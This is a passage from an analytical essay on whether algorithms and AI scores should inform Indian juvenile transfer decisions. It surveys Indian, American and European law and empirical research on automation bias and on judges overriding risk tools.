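The evidence of human inconsistency is strong enough that nobody should defend the Boards by assuming they are accurate. If two Boards decide the same case differently, at least one is wrong, unless the law allows either answer. But a formula could be perfectly consistent and still wrong every time. For example, a rule that transferred every child whose name began with S would be consistent, even though a child's name is irrelevant to the decision.

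The comparisons that Grove and Meehl reviewed cannot settle the matter, because they depended on outcomes that someone could later check. Nobody can check a child's past capacity in this way, so a developer would have to rely on human decisions. If a model learned from the 742 SAMVAD judges and recommended whatever most of them favoured, it would recommend a transfer in every case like the one in which physical violence ended in death, even though the judges split 54 to 46 on that case. It would also learn that a pregnancy makes a transfer more likely. The orders would become consistent without anyone having found out which judges were right.

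A shared formula also repeats its mistakes in every district. India had about 700 Boards when the government counted them in 2018. If some of them mistake an average IQ for maturity, children who come before the other Boards escape that mistake, and the conflicting orders may alert a High Court. The same mistake in a formula would affect every child with an average IQ. Supporters of automation can reply that a shared mistake is easier to correct, since a programmer can change a formula in a day while retraining 700 Boards takes years. This advantage only helps once somebody has noticed the mistake, which could take a long time without a record of children's true capacity.

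Consistency still has some value of its own. If two boys of the same age and background do the same thing and only one of them faces an adult trial, he has a fair complaint even if nobody can say which decision was correct. But this argument supports a fixed age limit better than it supports an algorithm. The Act of 2000 treated all 17-year-olds alike without tests or software. Parliament gave up that consistency in 2015 in favour of looking at each child individually, which involves some variation between decision-makers.

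Language models may lack the consistency that makes a formula attractive, because their answers can vary from one run to the next. A developer can reduce this variation, but a small change in the wording of a probation officer's report might still change the answer. A points table avoids this problem because only the factors on its list affect the score, which excludes the report's wording and any other information not listed.

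### Structured professional judgement

Psychologists have developed a compromise between a formula and an unaided opinion, called structured professional judgement. The assessor must rate each factor on a fixed list according to written definitions, but then reaches an overall conclusion without being bound by a total. SAVRY, the instrument in the Catalan study, works this way. An assessor cannot forget to ask about drug use or violence at home, and anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can see which ratings led to it. The assessor can also take account of something unusual about the child that no list would include.

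SAVRY assesses risk, not capacity. The Risk-Sophistication-Treatment Inventory, an American instrument for transfer decisions, is a closer match for Section 15. It covers a young person's dangerousness, maturity and likely response to treatment, but only maturity clearly belongs in a preliminary assessment. SAMVAD notes that clinicians have had little guidance on how to define such psychological terms, and that critics think both instruments take too little account of normal adolescent development.

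The NIMHANS form already resembles structured professional judgement, since it lists possible impairments of a child's social judgement and does not add them up. SAMVAD wants the form to become the standard method throughout India, partly because mental health professionals are scarce. SAMVAD is recommending its own institute's method, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

Such evidence would start with reliability, meaning how far two trained assessors agree about the same child. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

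kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose that two assessors each find a lack of capacity in half of all children and agree on 70 per cent of them. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. Studies of SAVRY have generally found fairly good agreement between trained raters. But those raters judged the risk of violence, often for a research project and from the same documents, and busy experts assessing maturity in Indian districts may well agree less.

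Judges who agreed completely on the factors could still disagree on the decision. In every case in the SAMVAD study, at least 70 per cent of the judges appreciated the importance of the boy's circumstances, but the judges still split over whether to transfer him. They disagreed about how much weight to give those circumstances, which a list of factors does not settle. The form could prevent a Board from overlooking neglect or an intellectual disability, but it might also draw attention away from criminal intent because it has no question about intent.

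Researchers could test how much the form helps by repeating the study with the Boards' social workers included. Half of the judges would receive the six cases alone, and the other half would receive the same cases with a completed NIMHANS form. If the form makes decisions more consistent, the second group should divide less evenly. If the share favouring transfer moved from 54 per cent to either 80 or 20 per cent, the chance that two judges disagree would fall from 50 to 32 per cent. At 80 per cent, however, most such boys would go to the Children's Court, while at 20 per cent most would stay before the Board.

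## What do laws and courts let an algorithm do in such decisions?

India has no AI rule specifically for the Boards, but its High Courts and Supreme Court have produced policies for courts in general. American and European law has dealt with similar tools for longer. Some of these rules forbid only decisions that an algorithm makes alone, while others keep AI out of a judge's reasoning altogether. Only the first kind would let a Board consider a score along with the rest of the file and then write its own order.

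A risk score estimates what a boy may do in future. A program could instead estimate how mature he was at the time of the alleged offence, producing what may be called a capacity score. Some rules that ban risk scores do not mention capacity. No Board is known to use a capacity score, but a developer would have good reason to offer one, because the Board must assess capacity.

### High Courts that keep AI out of the reasoning

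The Gujarat High Court issued the strictest of the detailed policies in April 2026, for itself and the district courts below it. Under clause 8, reproduced by TaxGuru, nobody may use AI "directly or indirectly" to interpret facts, weigh arguments or decide a case, or to "substantially influence" a finding. AI may not sort evidence, judge its relevance or summarise testimony. It also may not write a judgment, even if a judge reviews the result, as Scroll also reported. Anyone who breaks the policy commits misconduct.

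A magistrate in Gujarat who considered a score would almost certainly break this policy, which explicitly covers risk-assessment software. A second rule would make a capacity score hard to produce. The people bound by the policy may not enter health data into a private AI system, even one the High Court has approved, and a psychologist's findings about a child are health data.

The policy applies to court staff and judicial officers, including the magistrate on a Board. However, it doesn't clearly cover the Board's two social workers, whom the state government appoints, or a psychologist at a government hospital, who could run a program and put its output in the report. If the report disclosed this, relying on the output would let AI indirectly influence the magistrate's finding. Otherwise, the magistrate would have no way of knowing that a program had been used.

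The policy is also inconsistent. Clause 7 lets a judge use AI to help interpret statutes and to produce an outline for a judgment, while clause 8 forbids using AI for "judicial reasoning" and "order drafting". Clause 8 overrides the rest of the policy, so the ban should prevail, but that leaves the permission to produce outlines with very little effect. A magistrate could not tell from the text whether she may ask AI for an outline of a transfer order.

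The High Court of Punjab and Haryana, whose judge sent back the Chandigarh case, has gone further on research, telling judicial officers not to use ChatGPT, Gemini and similar tools for legal research or for writing judgments, according to News Arena India. A judge of the same court had earlier used ChatGPT in deciding a bail plea, according to SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025). The instruction concerns judges who consult chatbots, so it would not clearly apply to a score from a specialised program that reached the Board in an expert's report.

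In July 2025, Kerala's High Court adopted a policy on the use of AI in the district courts, the first of its kind in India. It covers judges, support staff, interns and law clerks (Madhyamam, *Kerala HC issues policy prohibiting AI in judicial decision-making*) and bans the use of AI for decision-making and legal reasoning (Onmanorama, *Kerala HC bars district judiciary from using AI in decision-making, legal reasoning*, 2025). The policy is binding. Courts may use only approved tools, a person must verify the results, and a breach can lead to disciplinary action (Universidad de los Andes, database entry, *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*).

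Kerala's policy bars judges from using AI "to arrive at" findings or orders, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. This rule probably applies even to a capacity score that a Board merely considers, though a court would have to settle the point. The policy allows AI only as support and never for decision-making, and a capacity score has no use except in making the decision. Still, the wording leaves more room for argument than Gujarat's, because a magistrate could say that she arrived at the finding herself and that the score was one of many things she read.

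### The Supreme Court committee's draft

The Supreme Court of India's AI Committee published draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts on 3 June 2026. The full text accompanies the Court's notice *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), which gave the public until 15 July to respond. The regulations are not yet in force. ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant still called them a draft on 1 October. Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges* reports that on 28 November former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud suggested points to address before they become final.

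Even a final version would take effect in each state only when the Chief Justice of the High Court issued a notification, and different provisions could start on different dates.

The draft leaves unclear whether it covers Juvenile Justice Boards. It defines "Court" as the Supreme Court, the High Courts and "all Courts", including tribunals and statutory commissions that decide disputes. The case for including the Boards is fairly strong, since the 2015 Act gives a Board the powers of a magistrate, and a transfer order applies law to facts to determine a child's legal position. On the other hand, the committee specifically mentioned tribunals and commissions but not boards, and two of a Board's three members are not judges. The Children's Court is certainly covered, because it is a court in the ordinary sense. Naming the Boards in the definition would remove the doubt.

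If the draft does cover them, the most important provision is Regulation 20, a list of prohibited uses that no authority may relax. One item forbids a court to reach an outcome through "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". The draft defines this term broadly enough to include using a program's output merely to inform a decision. But because of the word "alone", the item would not apply to a Board that considered a score along with other material.

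Another item bans risk scoring "for any purpose", including predicting whether someone will reoffend, with no exception for a judge who treats the score as advice. A further item forbids using AI to predict or infer the future conduct of an accused person. These rules would prevent a Board from considering a machine-generated risk score at all. Chandrachud's own position is milder. He said that a risk score may provide some information but cannot replace an individual assessment.

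A capacity score would probably fall outside both bans. The draft defines risk scoring as estimating the probability of "a specified future behaviour", and a child's maturity at the time of an alleged offence is neither a behaviour nor in the future. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that the committee may have intended a wider ban, because the ban also covers judging the credibility of witnesses, which is not a prediction either. However, the definition does not support that reading.

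The draft's effect on a model trained on past cases would depend on what the developer taught it to predict.

| What the model learned from | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Later offending | Banned as risk scoring |
| Past Board orders | Barred by Regulation 16, which rules out predicting the outcome of disputes |
| Expert opinions on capacity | Not banned as such |

Whether the last kind of model is allowed would depend largely on whether it can be explained, because Regulation 20 also bans any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system that may materially affect a person's liberty. A system counts as explainable if it can account for the factors, weights and reasoning behind its output in a way that a judge or litigant can follow without technical training. A short logistic regression with published weights might meet this definition. A large language model can write reasons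 for its answer, but they should not satisfy the definition because they may not describe how it produced the answer.

An explainable capacity score would then need written approval from the High Court's AI Committee, because the draft does not list it as a permissible use. The committee would first have to receive an assessment of the system's training data and its risks of bias and error.

The simplest scores may fall outside the draft. It defines risk scoring as the use of an "AI System", and describes AI as machine-based and able to infer and learn from data. A probation officer who filled in SAVRY on paper and added up the ratings would be using neither a machine nor anything that learns, but the total could mislead a Board as much as a computer's score.

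### The human-in-the-loop duty

The draft relies heavily on a human in the loop, a person who must review and verify the system's output and make the final decision. AI may not perform "adjudication or sentencing" without this review, and a judge must treat its output on such questions as advice and evaluate it independently. Read literally, this suggests that AI may adjudicate as long as a person reviews the result. That would contradict other regulations, which reserve all questions of law and fact for judges and allow AI only to assist. The draft probably means only that a judge may look at AI output on a disputed question, which Gujarat forbids.

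Regulation 8 requires reasonable care in verifying AI output, but weakens this duty by letting the responsible officer skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. The exception should not apply to adjudication, where verification is part of the human-in-the-loop rule that nobody may relax. But a clerk might treat a summary of a social investigation report as preparation rather than adjudication, record that there was no time to check it, and pass it to the Board.

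Under the draft, AI output may go before a court as an independent source of evidence if whoever submits it fully discloses that AI produced it. A program could also influence the court through a psychologist who consults it and adopts its conclusion as her own opinion, and it is unclear whether she would have to disclose that. The separate duty to declare the use of AI in preparing evidence falls on the parties and their lawyers, so it does not apply to her.

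A child harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court that used the system, which would then have to judge its own conduct. The courts would audit their systems in-house and could not share the code or data with outside auditors. Chandrachud asked for independent audits, training for district judges and a way for litigants to challenge AI errors. A way to challenge errors would matter most for a child, because the three-month assessment may be over before any annual audit takes place.

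Until the regulations take effect, a Board in a state without its own policy is subject only to general law, including the duty to make an independent judgement under Section 15. Recent rulings show that the higher courts will also intervene when officials outside the ordinary courts misuse AI. On 2 September 2026 the Supreme Court cancelled a customs penalty of 4.25 billion rupees on a diamond trader because the officer had relied on nonexistent or misdescribed precedents, apparently produced by AI. This account comes from a Hindi report published by ETV Bharat two days later.

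In August, after a tax officer admitted a similar mistake, the Gujarat High Court ordered the state's tax authorities to follow instructions on AI and warned that violations would be contempt of court, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*. Both orders involved false legal citations, which anyone can check against a law report. These rulings offer little help against a Board that accurately reports a genuine score, because it has made no such error.

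### American courts: a hearing, and a chance to attack the score

American law approaches the problem through fair procedure and the rules of evidence. The leading case on transfer to adult court, *Kent v. United States* (1966), began in Washington in 1961, when police arrested Morris Kent, aged 16, for housebreaking, robbery and rape. The juvenile court judge sent him there without holding a hearing, giving reasons or ruling on his lawyer's requests, including one to see Kent's social service file. An adult court later sentenced Kent to between 30 and 90 years. The Supreme Court noted that the transfer could have meant a death sentence instead of about five years' confinement.

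The Court held that a child facing transfer must have a hearing, that his lawyer must have access to the records the judge considers, and that the judge must state reasons a higher court can review. The justices said a lawyer's job includes finding the weak points in what court staff have written about a child, rather than simply accepting it. Kent was over 21 by the time of the ruling, too old for the juvenile court, so the Court sent the transfer question to an adult court for a fresh hearing. The boy in Gurugram was in a similar position more than fifty years later.

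*Kent* does not prohibit scores. It would let a judge consider one, but the child's lawyer would need to see it and have a real chance to challenge it, which is difficult if the formula is secret. A risk score is also more relevant in American transfer law than under Section 15. The list of factors that the Court attached to its opinion includes the child's "sophistication and maturity", but also his record and the prospects for protecting the public. (In many states some teenagers reach adult court by statute or at a prosecutor's choice, without a hearing of this kind.)

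A trial judge in the District of Columbia was stricter in 2018, refusing to admit a SAVRY assessment in a juvenile case after defence lawyers attacked the research behind it. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned what should happen to the child within the juvenile system, not a transfer. But a judge may not consider an excluded score even as one factor among several, whether or not a computer produced it. A rule about reliable evidence could therefore cover scores calculated on paper, which the Indian draft seems to miss.

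Its weakness is that somebody has to make the challenge. The lawyers in Washington had the time and skill to study the research on a psychological instrument, but the defence in Chandigarh had five minutes to read the reports.

*State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, is the best-known decision allowing a risk score. Eric Loomis, an adult, pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting and received six years in prison. His sentencing report included scores from the commercial tool COMPAS, which rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the scores because the tool's workings were secret, and that he was entitled to a sentence based on himself, not on a group.

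The court rejected his challenge but ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also warn that the company keeps the formula secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, that no study had validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some research had raised questions about how it treated minorities. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges could consider COMPAS but not rely on it for the sentence.

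That distinction is hard to apply. The trial judge mentioned the high risk scores when he sentenced Loomis, and later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. He may well have been right, but neither he nor an appeal court could verify it. If *Loomis* applied to a Board, the Board could read a score as long as it gave independent reasons and the report contained the warnings. An order that discussed all four parameters at length would meet that standard even if the score had changed the result.

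### European rules on automated decisions

The European Union gives every accused child a right to an individual assessment. Under Article 7 of Directive 2016/800, the assessment must consider the child's personality and maturity, economic, social and family background, and any particular vulnerability. Qualified staff must carry it out with the child's involvement, and it should normally be ready before the indictment. It is meant to identify the child's needs for protection and education and to inform decisions in the case. An algorithm's score could not replace this assessment, but Article 7 does not stop a qualified person from using one as part of it.

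Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. A parallel EU directive for police and criminal justice contains a similar restriction, but lets national law authorise such decisions if the person can at least obtain human intervention. On an ordinary reading, neither would apply to a panel of three people who read a score and then wrote their own order.

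The EU's Court of Justice made this restriction harder to avoid in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

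So a score can legally count as the decision even if a person acts on it afterwards. If a court applied the same reasoning to a Board, it would ask how heavily the Board had relied on the score, and a magistrate's signature would not settle the matter. This is only an analogy, because the ruling concerned lending under the GDPR, and EU law does not apply in India.

Measuring how strongly a Board draws on a score would be hard. If Boards' decisions matched the score in 95 cases out of 100, the Boards might be deferring to it, or both might be based on the same obvious facts. Comparing decisions on similar files, half of them without the score, would help to tell these apart, but one child's lawyer could not do that on an appeal. The SCHUFA ruling would therefore be most useful against a tool that Boards followed almost automatically, and of little use against one that changed the result in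 a few difficult cases.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules about the tools themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses solely profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to the crime. The word "solely" again limits the ban, which would cover a model that used only a boy's age, nationality and family background but might not cover one that also used verified criminal history. The ban would not cover a capacity score because it does not predict crime.

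Such a score would still count as "high-risk", a category that includes AI meant to help judicial authorities interpret facts or apply the law to them. The Act permits high-risk systems but imposes duties on those who make and use them. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

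These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to free-standing tools such as those used by courts. A European court that considered a capacity score today would therefore have to follow the data protection rules, but not yet Article 14.

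### Only automated decisions, or any use?

The practical argument for keeping AI out of the reasoning is that such a rule is easier to enforce. Two or three people sign every transfer order, so a ban on decisions by algorithm alone will almost never apply to a Board. To enforce a rule against giving a score too much weight, an appeal judge has to work out what the members were thinking, whereas a complete ban requires only proof that they used the score. If Boards and experts had to record every tool they used, a child's lawyer could often prove that from the file.

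Another reason is public trust, and the Gujarat policy aims to prevent any situation that may erode it, according to the state's Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, in LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026). A boy facing a possible life sentence may reasonably want to know that the people who sent him to an adult trial formed their own view of him. Chandrachud also cites responsibility, because a judge, unlike a language model, has taken an oath, gives reasons and answers to higher courts.

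Supporters of the looser approach can answer that bans do not stop people from using AI. A magistrate with many pending cases and a chatbot on her phone may use it anyway, and she will have good reason to hide it. *India's AI court regulations put judicial accountability first*, in Forbes India, argues that the danger lies in tools that spread without rules, not in those that a court has approved and supervises. On this view, courts should test and explain an AI system before they trust it, much as they do with expert evidence, and disclosure and audits help people accept the results.

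A complete ban could also harm children. A program that read a boy's school records might find signs of an intellectual disability that his teachers, the probation officer and the psychologist had all missed. A sensible magistrate would then order a proper test. But Gujarat's policy would not let her use the program to examine the records, because that would count as evaluating evidence. Judges in the SAMVAD study often disagreed about the same cases, which suggests that the Boards could benefit from some kind of help.

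For capacity scores, though, the stricter rule seems better. Letting a Board consider a score makes sense only if the score contains useful information, and nobody can show that it does without a record of children's true capacity at the time of the offence to compare it with. A ban would therefore have little downside at present. The Indian draft already bans risk scores, and the committee could extend the ban to any AI estimate of an accused person's maturity or mental capacity at the time of an offence. The ban would need an exception for established psychological tests that a professional scores by computer. Experts would also have to disclose the AI tools they used, or a banned score could still reach the Board through a psychologist's report.

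The same reasoning does not support a ban on software that finds a missing document or flags that a test was designed for younger children, because the Board can check such output against the file in a few minutes. Such a rule would depend on telling the two kinds of output apart, which language models make harder. If a program condensed a probation officer's report and described the boy as "manipulative", a word the officer never used, the result would look like a summary but contain a judgement about his character.

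## Why do people often fail to correct the tool they supervise?

Many rules on AI in courts rely on a person to notice when a tool is wrong and override it. An override helps only when the tool is wrong and the person is right, and overriding a correct output adds a mistake.

Suppose that a tool gives the wrong answer in 15 cases out of 100. Its reviewers fix 40 per cent of those errors, so 9 of the 15 remain. They also wrongly override 5 per cent of the tool's 85 correct outputs, which adds about 4 errors. About 13 errors are left, so all that reviewing has removed fewer than two. In general:

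share of errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Here *e* is the share of cases the tool gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers fix, and *w* is the share of correct outputs that they override. The same reviewers would do better with a poor tool than with a good one.

| Tool's errors in 100 cases | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
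| 15 | 6 | 4.25 | 13.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.75 | 7.75 |

In the last row, review makes the results worse because reviewers have few errors to correct and many correct outputs they could wrongly change. Real reviewers might override the tool less often if they knew it was good, but they might also stop checking its outputs.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias can make people act on a wrong output or overlook something because the tool did not mention it. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students missed it far more often than students who had no aid. Many also followed wrong prompts from the aid although their instruments showed otherwise. A Board member using a program that summarises social investigation reports could overlook something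 in the same way. If the summary omitted a father's violence, a member who would have noticed it in the full report might never think to ask about it.

Experience only partly protects people from a tool's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

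It can be reasonable to pay less attention to a tool that is nearly always right, since most checks will find nothing. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 résumés. He gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. A court therefore can't assume that its staff will stay equally alert as the software improves, though a better tool won't always lead to worse decisions.

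Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees, can affect even people who do not trust the number. In an experiment published in 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice, loaded to show either a low or a high total, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled the high total proposed about eight months on average, and those who rolled the low total about five. A Board that read "maturity: 3 out of 10" at the top of a report might struggle to ignore the number, even after deciding that the scale meant nothing.

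### Time, information and blame

Checking a tool takes time that courts often lack. The news site Oneindia reports that senior advocate Neeraj Kishan Kaul, complaining to the Supreme Court about invented precedents in an opponent's filing, said a bench hears 70 to 80 matters a day. That leaves four or five minutes for each in a sitting of five or six hours. Boards have a different caseload, but their backlogs put them under pressure too. A tool saves no reading time if a board member must read everything to check it, so members are tempted to skip the check.

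Reviewers also need to know how the tool works and where it tends to fail. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey of judges in Virginia in which only 29 per cent were "very familiar" with the risk tool they used, and 22 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Training on chatbots is even rarer. The Indian legal group Alternative Law Forum cites a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44 per cent of the judges who responded used ChatGPT or similar tools for work, but only 9 per cent had received any training or information about AI.

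Even a well-trained reviewer with plenty of time needs independent information to check a tool's output against. Suppose a score depends on a defendant's age and record, and the judge knows nothing else about him. If she disagrees with the score, she is giving the same facts different weights, and there is no particular reason to expect her weights to be better. A Board is in a stronger position because its members meet the child. But if a psychologist has already adopted a program's conclusion, the Board may mistake her report for independent support for the program.

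Blame can also discourage overrides. Many of the Virginia judges interviewed for *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) described a lopsided risk. If a judge releases someone who commits another crime, the judge may suffer for it, but nobody finds out whether a person kept in prison would have been harmless. A judge can point to a low risk score as a second opinion if a release goes wrong. By the same logic, a judge who releases someone with a high score has ignored a warning that others can later find in the file.

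In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright considers this consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. The pattern could also arise if judges simply trusted the advice.

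In Albright's cases the protection from blame helped defendants, but it could easily hurt a boy before a Board. If a tool recommended transfer after a notorious killing, a magistrate who transferred the boy could cite the tool, while one who kept the case would have to defend that choice to an angry public.

### How Virginia's judges used their discretion

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for two groups. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people convicted of nonviolent felonies who had low scores, and raised the top of the recommended sentencing range for sex offenders who had high scores. Judges could depart from the recommendations for either group.

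Stevenson and Doleac first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. They had nearly the same measured risk, so any sharp difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff received sentences about 34 per cent longer. Judges therefore took the scores into account, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for an alternative received one.

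The researchers then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after Virginia introduced the scores. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for low scorers offset longer ones for high scorers. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age had a large weight in Virginia's nonviolent score, so defendants under 23 tended to score high. Judges were systematically more lenient with them than the tool recommended, but after the state adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of imprisonment still rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences rose by 12 per cent. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges following every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53 per cent.

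Whether judges were right to override the tool depends on what sentencing is for. Many of these overrides would count as errors if its only aim were to prevent crime, but judges have long given young people lighter sentences because, as Stevenson and Slobogin also argued, the young are less to blame. In their published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. A Board would have an even stronger defence for ignoring a high risk score, because future danger is not one of the four parameters.

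Judges also used their discretion unevenly, showing leniency more often to white defendants than to black defendants with the same high score. The researchers found no increase in racial disparity across the state, but did find one in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. A Board's overrides could be uneven in the same way. If members overrode transfer recommendations mainly for boys from educated families, who can explain themselves fluently, each override might look reasonable on its own, and the pattern would be visible only in a comparison across many cases.

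### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city had a narrower task than those in Virginia, because the law allowed them to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime before trial when they decided on bail. An algorithm predicted the same risks and recommended release or detention, but the judges often overrode it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether those overrides made the decisions more accurate.

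Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could compare what happened when lenient and strict judges released people with similar scores. They also held each judge's release rate constant, so that a judge could not outperform the algorithm merely by locking up more people. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 80 per cent to release.

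On this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Across all the judges, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent of the usual rate. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so Angelova and colleagues think the difference came from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems than the weaker judges did, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they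 detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

The two groups of judges had similar years of experience, political affiliations and demographic backgrounds, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A government that wanted to let only skilled people override the tool would find it hard to identify them from their CVs. It could identify them from their results in bail cases, because it can check whether released defendants return to court. It could not do this for the Boards, because nobody can check afterwards what a child was capable of.

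### A randomised trial with one judge

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, used a randomised trial to test another bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It calculates scores from a defendant's age and criminal history and recommends how strict the bail decision should be. The judge decided all of the roughly 1,900 cases in the trial, but saw the PSA's output only in a randomly selected group of them.

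*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data and found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It found only suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women whatever their risk, and stricter with men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later found that the PSA's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the PSA or a language model would have made them less accurate.

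This seems to contradict the study of the mid-Atlantic city, where replacing most judges' overrides with the algorithm's choices would have reduced misconduct. But the places and tools differed, and the Wisconsin trial involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good. The studies also compared people with algorithms differently. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA by its actual recommendations, which the earlier analysis had found might be unnecessarily severe. A tool can rank people well and still recommend detention too often. An Indian tool could have the same fault if its developer set the threshold for recommending transfer too low.

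### When agreement is nearly total

Press reports in 2021 said that Catalan prison officials departed from the rating of RisCanvi, the risk tool for adult prisoners, in only about 3 per cent of cases. RisCanvi uses information that prison professionals collect themselves, so they and the tool may agree because both rely on the same facts. Such close agreement therefore does not prove that people merely approve a tool's ratings, although it is often taken as proof.

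Officials cannot have corrected more errors than the number of ratings they changed. If RisCanvi were wrong in 15 cases out of 100 and officials changed its rating in 3, at least 12 errors would remain. A low override rate is reassuring only if someone has separately shown that the tool is rarely wrong.

### What the screeners in Allegheny County knew

Call screeners at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, resisted a tool's errors better than most people in these studies. They decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records, that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

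A technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some families, and the screeners did not know. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But they did not catch every error, and their decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so the score did influence them.

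They could do this because they had independent information. A screener had listened to the caller, could ask what the caller had seen, and could look up the family's records directly. If the score was high but the caller described a minor problem and the records showed nothing serious, the screener had good reason to doubt the score without knowing that the software had failed.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same hotline and found that workers also reduced racial disparities. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated reports about black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. In the workers' decisions, the gap was about 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. One was that it gave great weight to a family's past contact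 with public agencies, which may reflect poverty or close official attention more than danger to a child.

A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better for children. The workers could have closed cases that deserved an investigation, and if risk differed between the groups, equal rates would be the wrong target. Still, the workers' reasons concerned the tool's known weaknesses and the facts of the report. They had more information to base their decisions on than the weaker bail judges, who overreacted to unrelated cases.

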